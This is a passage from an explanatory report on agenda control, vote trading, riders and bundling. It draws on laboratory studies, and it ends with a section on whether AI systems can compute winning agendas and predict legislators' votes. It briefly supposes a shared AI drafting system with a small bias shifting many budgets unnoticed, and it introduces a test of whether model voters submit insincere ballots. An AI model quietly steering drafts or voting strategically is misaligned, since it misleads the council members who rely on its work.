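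The drafter's advantage seems greater in large districts. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, reports that large districts relied on low defaults and implied threats of closure to get more money than voters wanted to give. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 New York districts for the 1975–76 school year and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps people in a small district can more easily talk to the superintendent before the proposal is final.

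### Offers in the laboratory

Researchers can know what participants in an experiment want by paying them according to the outcome. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) gave one person the sole right to make proposals to a small committee. The proposer knew what each outcome was worth to every member, while the members knew only their own payoffs. In one version, the proposer could make only one offer, and a known default took effect if the committee rejected it. In another, the proposer could keep making offers. Other committees had an open agenda.

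Committees with an open agenda tended to choose the median option. A sole proposer moved the outcome in her own direction, but she left the others with considerably more than the model predicts, and she did no better with a single final offer than with repeated offers. Eavey and Miller concluded that an agenda monopoly lets its holder bargain, but not impose her favourite among the options that beat the default.

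One likely reason is that members haggled with the proposer before voting, and a persuasive member could hold out for more. The results resemble those of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers they find insulting, even though refusing costs them money, and proposers learn to expect it. Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996), in *Getting to the Core*, found that members also would not join a coalition if it meant voting against the interests of their earlier partners. These restraints probably matter more in a committee room than in a referendum, where thousands of people vote separately and nobody can negotiate for them.

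In *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, Lupia (1994) ran 160 small elections with students at the California Institute of Technology. In each election, a single setter could propose any policy from 0 to 999 against a known default. In three of the four experiments, voters saw the results and their own payoffs after each election, and setters held back from extreme proposals because voters could punish them later. The contrast was sharpest when voters had to decide without seeing the proposal. In those contested elections, setters who faced possible punishment proposed their own favourite policy in 19 of 68 cases, compared with 13 of 14 when Lupia withheld the results until the end.

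Voters who could see the proposal chose whichever option was better for the median voter in 35 of 38 contested elections. When they could not see it and had no other clue, they did so in 20 of 38, little better than chance. When they could not see it but knew that the setter had paid a substantial fee to make it, they did so in 16 of 17. A setter would not pay such a fee for a small change, so voters near the default could infer that the proposal was too far away for them.

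### Amendments and rival texts

The director's advantage mostly disappears if any member can easily amend her proposal. If she proposes 79, the median member moves to replace it with 50. The members who want 30 and 50 support the change, and the amended budget then beats the default with the votes of the members who want 50 and 90. Voters in a referendum can't amend the proposal. In *When Voters Make Laws*, Garrett and McCubbins give the example of a local bond measure, where residents may have to choose between overcrowded schools and the bond exactly as officials wrote it.

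A rival text has the same effect as an amendment if its author wants something different from the first drafter. If a second drafter wants the library budget as low as possible, she can beat the director's 79 by proposing 22, which is slightly closer to the median member's favourite. The director then has to come down and the second drafter has to come up, until both are near 50. But if the second drafter also wants 100, she has no reason to undercut the director. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested competing proposers in three-person committees and concluded that duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough by itself. Two offices that ask the same AI system for a draft, with similar instructions, may likewise add very little competition.

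A drafter also has no reason to offer members more than one proposal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, start from the prediction that an official who is allowed to offer voters two budgets at once should offer only one.

Members who are free to amend a proposal may still have only one usable text. Romer and Rosenthal trace the drafter's power to "barriers to entry", meaning whatever keeps others from proposing alternatives. They suggest that their model also fits popular initiatives in California, where anyone may propose a law but writing one is expensive. *Competitive Policy Development* argues that a well-developed draft can also give its writer informal agenda power, even if the rules give her none, because work put into one proposal does not carry over to another. Competition weakens that power, most of all when the competitors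 have very different political aims.

In the council example, the budget the director can get depends on how much effort a rival draft takes. Suppose the rules allow one amendment, and a member dislikes preparing it as much as having the budget move 10 further from her favourite. If the director proposes 79, the member who wants 30 will prepare an amendment to 30, because it would win. If the director proposes 55, the lowest amendment that could beat it is just over 45. That would gain this member less than 10, so she doesn't prepare one. The median member would gain only 5 from an amendment, so the director gets 55. If members disliked preparing an amendment only as much as a budget 2 further away, the director would get 51. If nobody had time to prepare one, the director could get 79.

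### When the draft comes from an AI system

The model applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. An AI-written draft gives its sponsor the power described here if the group must decide before anyone can prepare a workable alternative, and if a majority would rather pass the draft than live with the default. A budget that arrives the night before a legal deadline fits these conditions well, as does the renewal of an expiring ordinance if most members want to keep the service it pays for. The sponsor has little of this power if the council can send the draft back and keep a tolerable default in the meantime.

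AI can either create this kind of monopoly or break it. If only the director's office has a capable system, she can produce a long, polished ordinance that part-time members cannot match. If every member has one, amendments take less work to write, so the director can gain less. But somebody still has to check the figures, get legal advice, file the amendment on time and persuade colleagues to read it.

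Fast drafting may also remove a clue that members use. In Lupia's experiment, voters learned something from the setter's willingness to pay for a proposal. If a system can write an ordinance in minutes, a finished text no longer shows that somebody cared enough to work on it for months. Members who read only a summary would then be close to Lupia's worst case, in which voters knew the default but not the proposal.

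The model also assumes that the drafter wants a particular result and knows roughly how far the median member will go. That assumption holds if the director tells a chatbot to aim for 79 or edits its draft to reach that figure. If a clerk asks only for a reasonable library budget, the model doesn't predict a figure near 79. But the council would still pass anything between 20 and 80, so whatever figure the system wrote in that range would become the budget unless someone amended it. If many councils used the same system, a small bias in it could shift many budgets without anyone intending it.

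Most ordinances contain more than one number. When a draft covers several questions, no single upper limit like 80 applies, and the drafter can choose any combination that a majority prefers to the default. She can offset a clause that most members dislike with another that they badly want.

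## How does combining issues pass measures that would fail alone?

Combining issues can pass measures that would fail alone because members can vote only on the whole package, so a large gain from one part makes up for a smaller loss from another. Even a clause that no member wants can pass this way.

### Two trades and a rider

Suppose a council of three is considering a footbridge in voter 1's district and a playground in voter 2's. All three districts would pay for both. The table shows what each voter gains or loses compared with the default, in thousands of dollars. It covers cheap projects, then more expensive ones, then a flood-protection plan to which the drafter has added a contract for a friend's firm.

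| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap footbridge | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1–2 |
| Cheap playground | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1–2 |
| Both cheap projects | +4 | +4 | −2 | +6 | Passes 2–1 |
| Expensive footbridge | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Expensive playground | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Both expensive projects | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | Passes 2–1 |
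| Flood plan | +3 | +3 | +3 | +9 | Passes 3–0 |
| Friend's contract | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Fails 0–3 |
| Flood plan with contract | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 | Passes 3–0 |

The cheap projects are worth building, but they fail in separate votes because two mild opponents outvote one strong supporter. Logrolling, in which members agree to back each other's measures, lets these projects pass. It also lets the expensive projects pass by the same 2–1 vote, even though they cost the council more than they bring in, so the vote count doesn't show whether a deal benefits the council overall.

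With three voters, a pair of projects like these passes whenever each sponsor gains more than half of what her project costs the other two, but it raises the council's total only if she gains more than the full cost to them. The same thresholds apply in a larger council when a bare majority of members combine one project each, because half of each project's cost to others falls on members outside the deal.

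The contract is a rider, an unpopular provision that passes because the drafter attached it to a popular bill. Nobody traded anything for it. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the theory and experiments, points out that no exchange of votes would have passed a clause like this, since no voter wants it. Like the library's director with her budget, the drafter could have taken nearly all of the benefit, because a contract that cost each member 2.9 would still have passed. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) treats riding as separate from logrolling and more threatening.

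Amendments also affect riders and logrolls differently. If a member moves to strike out the contract, the motion passes 3–0, so a rider survives only if members can't amend the bill or haven't noticed the clause. At least two members know about a logroll because they agreed to it, but the drafter may be the only person who knows about a rider, and if an AI system wrote the text, possibly nobody does.

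The logroll is more robust, but an amendment can still defeat it. Suppose voter 3 moves to drop the cheap playground from the package. Voter 1 would then get 5 instead of 4, and voter 3 would lose 1 instead of 2, so the motion passes 2–1 if they vote sincerely. The footbridge alone then loses to the default. This is a majority cycle: the package beats the default, the default beats the footbridge alone, and the footbridge alone beats the package. If voter 1 looks ahead, she will vote against dropping the playground. Otherwise, the deal depends on whether the chair allows the amendment.

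Putting the projects in one bill also means the voters don't have to trust each other. If the council voted on the footbridge first and voter 2 supported it as agreed, voter 1 would save 1 by then voting against the playground. A single vote on both projects prevents this. Members who meet year after year may not need a combined bill, because anyone who breaks a promise risks losing support for her own projects later.

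### Cutting projects into pieces

An agenda setter can do even better if she can divide measures as well as combine them. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) develops a theory of a proposer who does both, and Casella and Macé illustrate it with figures like those for the expensive projects.

Voter 3 could also have a project, a bus shelter worth +3 to her and −2 to each of the others. If the chair puts all three projects in one bill, every voter loses 1 overall and the bill fails 0–3. So the chair writes three bills instead. The first pays for half of the footbridge and half of the playground, the second for half of the footbridge and half of the shelter, and the third for half of the playground and half of the shelter.

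On the bill for the footbridge and playground, voters 1 and 2 each gain 1.5 from their own half-project and lose 1 on the other, a net gain of 0.5, so both vote yes. Voter 3 loses 2. The other two bills work the same way, with a different voter losing each time. All three bills pass 2–1, and the council ends up with the three projects it would have rejected unanimously in a single vote. Each voter gains 0.5 twice and loses 2 once, so she ends up 1 worse off than if nothing had passed.

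Looking ahead doesn't help the members here, because each bill gives two of them a reason to support it whatever happens to the other bills. As in the four-policy example, only a binding agreement to reject every bill would protect them. Câmara and Eguia show that, under fairly general assumptions, the agenda that is best for the setter leaves a majority of members no better off, and possibly worse off.

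### Does trading votes help the group?

The strongest case for logrolling, or vote trading, comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they argued that groups rarely face a single decision, and that trading votes lets members use their influence on the questions they care about most. In an appendix, Tullock went further and claimed that trading would find the Condorcet winner where one exists and get rid of majority cycles where none does.

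William Riker and Steven Brams answered in 1973 with an example in which trading hurts everyone. As Casella and Macé set it out, three voters face six proposals, which are lettered P to U here:

| | P | Q | R | S | T | U | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Voter 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

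If no one trades votes, every proposal passes 2–1 and every voter gains 2. But voter 2 mildly likes P, which voter 3 hates, and voter 3 mildly likes Q, which voter 2 hates. Voters 2 and 3 therefore agree to defeat both proposals. Each gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4, so each ends up 2 better off. Voter 1, who was not part of the deal, ends up 6 worse off.

Voters 1 and 2 then make the same kind of deal over R and S, and voters 1 and 3 make one over T and U. As a result, all six proposals fail. Each voter gains 2 from each of her two deals and loses 6 from the deal she wasn't in, so she ends with 0 instead of 2. Each deal benefits the two voters who make it, but all three voters end up worse off because each is harmed by the deal that leaves her out.

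The example proves that trading can make everyone worse off, but not that it usually does. It also allows only pairs of voters to trade. If all three could negotiate together, they would cancel the deals.

Casella and Palfrey (2018) give a more general account of vote trading in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*. In their model, members hold a ballot for each proposal and can give ballots to one another before the vote. A group of members trades whenever everyone in it would gain if the vote took place immediately afterwards. Trading stops when no group can make such a trade, and Casella and Palfrey call the resulting distribution of ballots stable.

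Earlier theorists had worried that vote trading might never end. Casella and Palfrey proved that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable distribution of ballots, whatever the number of members and proposals. If every possible trade has some chance of happening, the members are certain to reach a stable distribution eventually. In the simplest case, each trader gives up a ballot on a proposal she cares less about and receives one on a proposal she cares more about. Ballots therefore move towards the members who value them most, which can't continue forever.

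They also proved that if any group may trade, including the whole committee, no alternative to a stable outcome is better for everyone. The group's total can still fall. Suppose that in Riker and Brams's example, voters 2 and 3 follow their deal over P and Q with another over R and U. Casella and Macé note that trading then stops permanently. Voters 2 and 3 end up with 5 each and voter 1 with −8. The total has fallen from 6 to 2, but no other outcome would help voter 1 without hurting voter 2 or 3.

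An argument R. E. Park made in 1967 undermines Tullock's claim about the Condorcet winner. When members' views on one proposal don't depend on what happens to the others, the only combination of decisions that can be a Condorcet winner is the one the group would reach by voting on each proposal separately, without trading. Any other combination goes against the majority on at least one proposal, and that majority would prefer the same combination with that decision reversed. Trading can therefore preserve or restore a Condorcet winner, but it cannot produce one that separate votes would miss.

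Casella and Palfrey show that vote trading always ends at the Condorcet winner, if there is one, when the committee has three members or only two proposals. With more than three members and more than two proposals, it may end somewhere else. They suggest that combining many proposals into a few could therefore sometimes help, because it leaves fewer trades to make. In their model, the problem is worse when members look ahead to the end of the trading, because there may then be no stable distribution of votes to reach.

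*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) tested the theory with students at Columbia University. Committees of five faced two or three proposals, and everyone could see what each result was worth to every member. For two or three minutes, members could offer a vote on one proposal in return for a vote on another. The computer then cast each vote the way its holder wanted.

Nearly all groups (96%) traded votes at least once. Depending on the version, 64% to 76% of the final vote distributions were stable, and members mostly ended up with extra votes on the proposals where the theory predicted they would. But only 17% to 26% of trades gave both partners an immediate gain. Many of the remaining trades added votes on a proposal the trader cared about without changing any result, perhaps as insurance against later trades by other members. In all three versions, the most common outcome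 was the one the group would have reached without trading.

The students weren't good at predicting where their trades would lead. On average, a trade was twice as likely to leave both partners worse off at the end as better off. Experienced legislators, who often have staff to help them count votes, may do better. They also face a different problem, because they exchange promises instead of ballots. Casella and Palfrey note that in the US Congress, much of the trading happens inside committees while members write the bills. This gives whoever assembles the bill a lot of influence over which trades happen.

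Logrolling, or vote trading, can pass measures that a few people badly need, but it can also fund wasteful projects that no majority would support individually. Casella and Macé conclude that it improves on ordinary majority voting only under strong assumptions. A group that wants the benefits has to assess the value of each deal, because willing partners and a large majority don't show that a deal is worthwhile.

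### Popular measures that fail together

Combining measures can also defeat them. Suppose a five-member council is considering a cycle lane, longer library hours and a tree-planting scheme. Each member cares equally about all three and supports a package if she likes at least two of its parts.

| | Cycle lane | Library hours | Trees | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
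| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Fails 2–3 |

Each measure has a majority, but the package doesn't, because a different pair of voters opposes each part. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) points out, for a case of the same size, that the group would even prefer the exact opposite of the package, in which every decision goes against the majority. A chair who dislikes all three measures can defeat them by putting them in one bill, without persuading anyone.

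The paradox needs closely divided opinion. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) cites a rule that it can't occur if the majorities on the separate issues average at least three-quarters. The paradox requires more than half of the members to be on the losing side of more than half of the issues. This means that more than a quarter of all the members' positions, counting one per member on each issue, must be losing ones. If the majorities average at least three-quarters, at most a quarter of the positions are losing ones. The council's majorities average only three-fifths.

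Broad agreement among members also rules out the paradox. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), it can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. Voters 1 and 2 disagree on two of the three measures, or 67%, which is above that limit.

A large package can pass unanimously even when most of its measures would fail separately. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example in which seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine measures because each voter likes four and dislikes five, although seven of the nine would pass separately. If every voter held the opposite view on every measure, the package would pass 7–0 even though seven of its nine measures would fail separately. A unanimous vote for a long bill is therefore weak evidence that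 most of its measures have majority support.

Splitting the package doesn't necessarily help if a hostile setter decides where to split it. Jones and colleagues give an example with 13 voters and 21 measures. A majority supports each of 11 measures and opposes each of the other 10. The setter gets the opposite result on all 21 by putting the 11 popular measures in one bill, which gets only two votes, and the 10 unpopular ones in another, which passes 10–3.

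Jones and colleagues constructed that example to show how much a setter could achieve. When they combined issues at random, voting on the whole package benefited the group slightly on average. But their simulations and their analysis of American survey data suggest that most sets of voters and issues are open to manipulation by someone who chooses the packages for that purpose. They assume that this person knows everyone's views, that members vote sincerely and that each member cares equally about every issue. The last assumption matters because a member with one overriding concern will vote on that and ignore the rest of the package.

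### Offers that nobody collects

Each of these packages faced one vote. A chair who can change the package after every vote has another resource if the package includes money. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proved that adding money to any decision can give the setter full control. The paper is an earlier version of their work on setters who choose each proposal as they go.

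Suppose three districts are due to receive $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 in grants. The chair has no vote, but only she can make proposals, and she wants the money for a project that no member cares about. Each member anticipates later rounds and votes for a proposal only if passing it will leave her district at least $1,000 better off than rejecting it. The table shows the final division of the money, in thousands of dollars, by the number of rounds of proposals left while the original grants are still in force.

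| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Chair's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounds left | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| One round left | 21 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
| Two rounds left | 22 | 0 | 1 | 67 |
| Three rounds left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 |

With one round left, the chair needs two votes, so she offers members 1 and 2 slightly more than their grants and takes everything from member 3. With two rounds left, the members know that refusing her will lead to that result. Member 3 expects nothing and will accept 1, while member 1 expects 21 and will accept 22. The chair no longer needs member 2, who gets nothing. With three rounds left, member 2 expects nothing from refusing and member 3 expects 1, so she can win their votes by offering 1 to member 2 and 2 to member 3.

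If the council reached the last round with the grants unchanged, the chair would offer 31 to member 2. She never pays it, but because the other members know she would offer it, she can win over member 3 cheaply one round earlier. That in turn lets her win over member 2 cheaply the round before that.

The last 3 is there only because members insist on a gain of at least $1,000. Ali and colleagues find that a setter who can divide money as finely as she likes ends up transferring nothing to anyone. An auditor checking the adopted budget for favours to the members who voted for it would find none or almost none.

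As long as some member still has something to lose, the setter can take a little from that member and share it among everyone else, including herself. Everyone else gains, so the proposal can pass under simple majority or any other voting rule that gives no single member a veto. This meets the condition for the setter's control in the paper's main theorem. Three rounds are enough whether a proposal needs a simple majority or two-thirds of the votes.

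A chair can combine issues to win on policy as well as money. If she wants a zoning plan that most members oppose, she can put it in the same bill as the districts' grants. Combining issues may also be wasteful. In a version of the model with public projects, the chair gets every project approved, including those that cost more than they are worth, and takes the benefits while the voters pay.

Adding other policy questions can work in a similar way. Suppose the library's director wants a budget of $100,000, while the default and the median member's favourite are both $50,000. If the budget is the only issue, she cannot raise it above $50,000. But if she can also make proposals about parking charges and park opening hours, she can combine a slightly larger library budget with a change in parking charges that a majority likes.

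The director can do this even if the parking charges and opening hours are already as she wants them, because she can concede on them temporarily. With three issues and enough rounds, she can generally get her favourite outcome on all of them, so the parking charges end up back where they started and the library gets its $100,000. In the published version of the paper, Ali and colleagues say more cautiously that the agenda setter "may benefit" from linking issues. She gains nothing if she could already get what she wanted. If a member can move to take the other questions out of the discussion, she is left with a single issue and a budget of $50,000.

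## Can AI systems work out a winning agenda or bundle?

In the examples so far, the agenda setter knew what every member wanted and had already found a winning order or package. A real setter has to learn the members' preferences, find an order or package that gives her the result she wants and, if she chooses proposals as she goes, revise her plan after each vote.

Ordinary software can do the calculations in most cases a council would face. Learning what members want is harder, and language models could make the most difference there.

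### Building an order from the back

Bredereck and colleagues studied a chair who knows every member's full ranking and expects everyone to vote sincerely. They give a method for each of two voting procedures, successive and amendment, that finds a voting order that makes her favourite option win or shows that none exists. Both methods run in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of options and members.

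Suppose the council with the vacant plot considers a fourth option, a car park, which the chair wants. The members rank the options like this, best first:

- Voter 1: clinic, library, car park, empty plot
- Voter 2: library, car park, empty plot, clinic
- Voter 3: empty plot, clinic, library, car park

All three members prefer the library to the car park. Under the successive procedure, the chair can still get the car park by building the order from the back:

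1. She puts the car park last.
2. Just before it, she needs an option that would lose to it. The library and the clinic would both beat the car park, but the empty plot would lose 1–2, so she puts the empty plot third.
3. Next, she needs an option that would fail while the empty plot and the car park are still to come. The library would pass with the votes of voters 1 and 2. Only voter 1 would accept the clinic, so she puts the clinic second.
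4. The library goes first. Only voter 2 prefers it to all three of the others, so it fails.

The council rejects the library, the clinic and the empty plot in turn, and ends up with a car park. If the chair had put the clinic before the library, the library would have won.

She never has to undo a step, because an option that would fail now would also fail if more options came after it. If every remaining option would pass as soon as it came up, no order works and she can stop. This makes the method fast. With 20 options and 100 members, it needs only about 40,000 basic steps, even though there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

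Under the amendment procedure, an option can win if a chain of majority wins connects it to every other option. Here the car park beats the empty plot, which beats the clinic, which beats the library. If the chair starts with the library against the clinic and works back up the chain, the car park wins again. A tool that puts amendments in voting order, like the Italian Senate's, could include this method if someone supplied the members' rankings.

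If the chair chooses each proposal after the previous vote and members look ahead, she needs a table like the one in the four-policy example. She can fill in each column from the one before it. With 20 options and 19 rounds, this takes at most 7,600 comparisons, which is also trivial for a computer.

### How often a different order would matter

A fast method doesn't help a chair if no voting order produces the outcome she wants. Bredereck and colleagues ran their methods on 135 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of real preference data. For each set, they calculated the share of options, excluding the original winner, that could win under some order. The table gives the averages.

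| Procedure | Three or four options (108 sets) | Seven or more options (27 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Amendment | 0% | 3.5% |

The zero means that all 108 smaller sets had a Condorcet winner, so none had a cycle like the council's. The successive procedure still gave a chair some ability to change the outcome in those sets, because a Condorcet winner can lose under that procedure.

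These figures probably understate what an agenda setter could do in a legislature, because the data did not come from parliamentary votes and they leave out her power to write new options.

### Gaps in what the chair knows

A chair rarely knows every voter's full ranking. Suppose she knows how voters 1 and 2 rank the four options, but knows only that voter 3 likes the car park least. With the order she found, the car park still wins if voter 3 likes the empty plot best. Otherwise the library or the clinic wins. Researchers therefore call the car park a possible winner. It is not a necessary winner, which is an option that wins whatever the missing rankings turn out to be.

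Bredereck and colleagues show that gaps like this can make the calculation much harder:

| Question | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| With full rankings, can some order make this option win? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| With gaps, might this option win? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| With gaps, is this option certain to win? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

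Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists. The results for gaps hold even if the chair has already fixed the order. A chair who wants certainty therefore has an easier job under the successive procedure, where she can quickly check whether a given order guarantees her result.

Most chairs would settle for good odds, which are much easier to calculate. A computer can fill in the gaps at random 10,000 times, using the chair's beliefs about what is likely, and count how often an order works. This estimates the order's chance of success to within about one percentage point. If voter 3 is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, the car park order works one time in three. The chair can then test other orders the same way, or try to find out what voter 3 thinks.

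### Choosing a package that passes

Packages are harder to choose than voting orders, even when the agenda setter knows everyone's views. In *How to Put Through Your Agenda in Collective Binary Decisions*, Alon, Bredereck and colleagues (2013) studied a leader who wants certain proposals to pass and can add others to the same vote. Each member accepts a package if she supports more than half of the proposals in it.

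Their example has four voters and five proposals. Here the proposals are council measures, and the setter wants the parking charge and the park fee to pass.

| | Library hours | Trees | Cycle lane | Parking charge | Park fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

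The charge and the fee have two supporters each, so neither has a majority. The setter can try adding the other measures:

| Package | Vote |
|---|---|
| Charge and fee | Fails 0–4 |
| Charge, fee and library hours | Passes 3–1 |
| Charge, fee and trees | Passes 3–1 |
| Charge, fee and cycle lane | Fails 2–2 |
| Charge, fee, library hours and trees | Fails 2–2 |
| All five | Passes 4–0 |

The package passes with either of the two popular measures added, but not with both. Adding the cycle lane as well makes the vote unanimous, even though only half of the members want one. The setter therefore can't just keep adding popular measures until the package passes. Alon and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, even for a leader who only wants to find any package that a majority would accept.

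An honest clerk may also need to work out which package will pass. In the earlier example of Anscombe's paradox, a five-member council supported a cycle lane, longer library hours and tree planting separately, but rejected the three as a package by 2–3. Suppose the clerk instead proposes to approve the first two and reject the tree planting, and members vote for the proposal if they agree with at least two of its three decisions. It passes 4–1 and follows the majority on two of the three questions.

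*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* proves that, whatever the members' views, some proposal matches the majority on more than half of the issues and survives the vote, meaning it has at least as many supporters as opponents. A computer can find one in polynomial time. But determining whether a proposal could match the majority on even one more issue than this guarantees, and still survive the vote, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

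### What a hard problem protects against

Hardness results describe how the computation required grows in the worst cases as a problem gets larger, so a particular chair's problem may still be easy. If she can add any combination of 20 measures to a bill, there are about a million possible packages, and a computer can test them all in seconds.

Testing every possible package of 100 measures is impossible, but Alon and colleagues show that finding a winning package is still tractable when there are few voters. If measures are grouped by which members support them, a council of five has only 32 kinds, and the setter only has to decide how many of each kind to include. Party discipline may have the same effect in a parliament, because six parties that vote as blocs give only 64 kinds.

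Some hardness proofs also depend on numbers far larger than any legislature would have. Bredereck and colleagues prove that when voters have different weights, as party blocs do, deciding whether an option might win under the successive procedure is NP-complete with only three options. Their proof relies on the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals, which is hard only when the numbers are enormous. For parties that share a few hundred seats, a computer can solve it almost instantly.

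The setter also needs only one package that works, and she can check any candidate by counting the expected votes. So she can use trial and error, or ask a language model for suggestions and discard the ones that fail. A member who wants proof that no package could get the park fee passed has a harder task, because she has to rule out every possible package. Computational hardness may therefore hinder a watchdog more than it hinders the setter.

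Computational difficulty gives the most protection when there are many measures, many members with different views, and few patterns in who supports what. Choosing the order of votes can also be difficult when issues are linked. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* cites work by Conitzer and colleagues on groups that vote on several issues one at a time, which found that choosing an order to influence the outcome is computationally demanding. If members vote sincerely, the order can affect the outcome in that setting only if their views on one issue depend on what they have decided about another.

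A chair who is only ordering a list of rival options faces no computational barrier. Her main obstacle is that she may not know how the members would vote.

### Predicting legislators' votes

Researchers have tested whether language models can supply that missing information. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave five models speeches from debates in the European Parliament and asked how each speaker voted. The test set had 1,548 speeches, half by members who voted for the proposal and half by members who voted against.

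| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.2% |
| The political group's usual vote in past data | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 67.1% |
| Mistral Large | 75.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% |
| The group's actual majority in the same vote | 88.3% |

GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as the last method, which nobody could use in advance because it requires knowing how the rest of the group voted. But the models had the member's speech on the proposal. When GPT-4o had only the debate topic and the member's gender, its accuracy fell to 50.4%. A chair who has to set the agenda before the debate doesn't have the speeches either, though she may know each member's party and voting record, which this version of the test left out.

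GPT-4o also made mistakes that would matter to someone counting votes. It sometimes mistook criticism of how a policy was working for opposition to the proposal, and it missed irony. Its accuracy was 88.5% for the liberal Renew group but 66.2% for the Greens.

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, came closer to a chair's situation. They asked a model to vote as a particular member, given the member's name, age, country, national party, European group and a few other details. The model also saw anonymised speeches by the groups' representatives, but not the member's own speech. The data covered 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals in 2024. To avoid testing whether a model remembered the results, they used Llama 3 models, whose training data ended before the first of these votes.

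The best model had a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666, because 77% of the actual votes were in favour. The model correctly predicted the majority position of each political group 86% of the time. It almost never predicted abstentions, and it did worst on groups at the edges of the political spectrum.

Much of this success seems to come from knowing who the member is. The member's national party was the strongest predictor. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones that argued the opposite side, the score for one version of the test fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. A chair already knows each member's party, so she may learn little from such a model about a party-line vote.

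Outside Europe, *Political Actor Agent* (2024) uses language-model agents to simulate a legislature and predict its recorded votes. Kreutner and colleagues report that agent-based methods have outperformed earlier ones, but only in the United States, where the two-party system makes the task simpler.

All of these studies tested models much weaker than today's, so current accuracy is probably higher. But an agenda setter needs more than predictions of yes-or-no votes on finished proposals. To arrange a vote among rival options, she has to know how members rank them, including any she has not yet written. To build a package, she also has to know how strongly members feel about each part.

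There is some evidence that models can make these finer distinctions about citizens. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well models predict which of two policy proposals a person would choose, with proposals drawn from the programmes of the Brazilian presidential candidates Lula and Bolsonaro. In 21 of 24 cases, the models were more accurate than a simple "bundle rule", which relies on which candidate's programme each proposal comes from. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that the rule could not help, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

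Small errors can add up over a sequence of votes. The budget example needed four majorities in a row. If a setter has a 90% chance of predicting each one correctly, and her errors are independent, a plan fixed in advance works only about 66% of the time. A setter who can adapt does better, because each recorded vote gives her new information. With four options, a sincere member could have any of 24 rankings, and her vote between two of them rules out half of those rankings.

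Sometimes people state their preferences directly, so the setter doesn't need to predict them. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* mentions that some voting advice applications, such as Smartvote, already try to account for how much each issue matters to the user. Members of a council or citizens' assembly may tell an AI mediator what they want before it drafts a common statement. Whoever controls such a system could have better information about preferences than any of the prediction studies provided.

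### Strategic voters and biased committee members

A system that could find a winning agenda might not use it, or might use it only when asked. Two studies from June 2026 look at related behaviour, but neither tests agenda setting.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can gain by voting insincerely. The test consists of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. The model plays one voter, sees the other four ballots and may submit any valid ballot. There are at most 120 possible ballots, so a program can try them all to check whether an insincere one would produce a winner that the model's voter prefers. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

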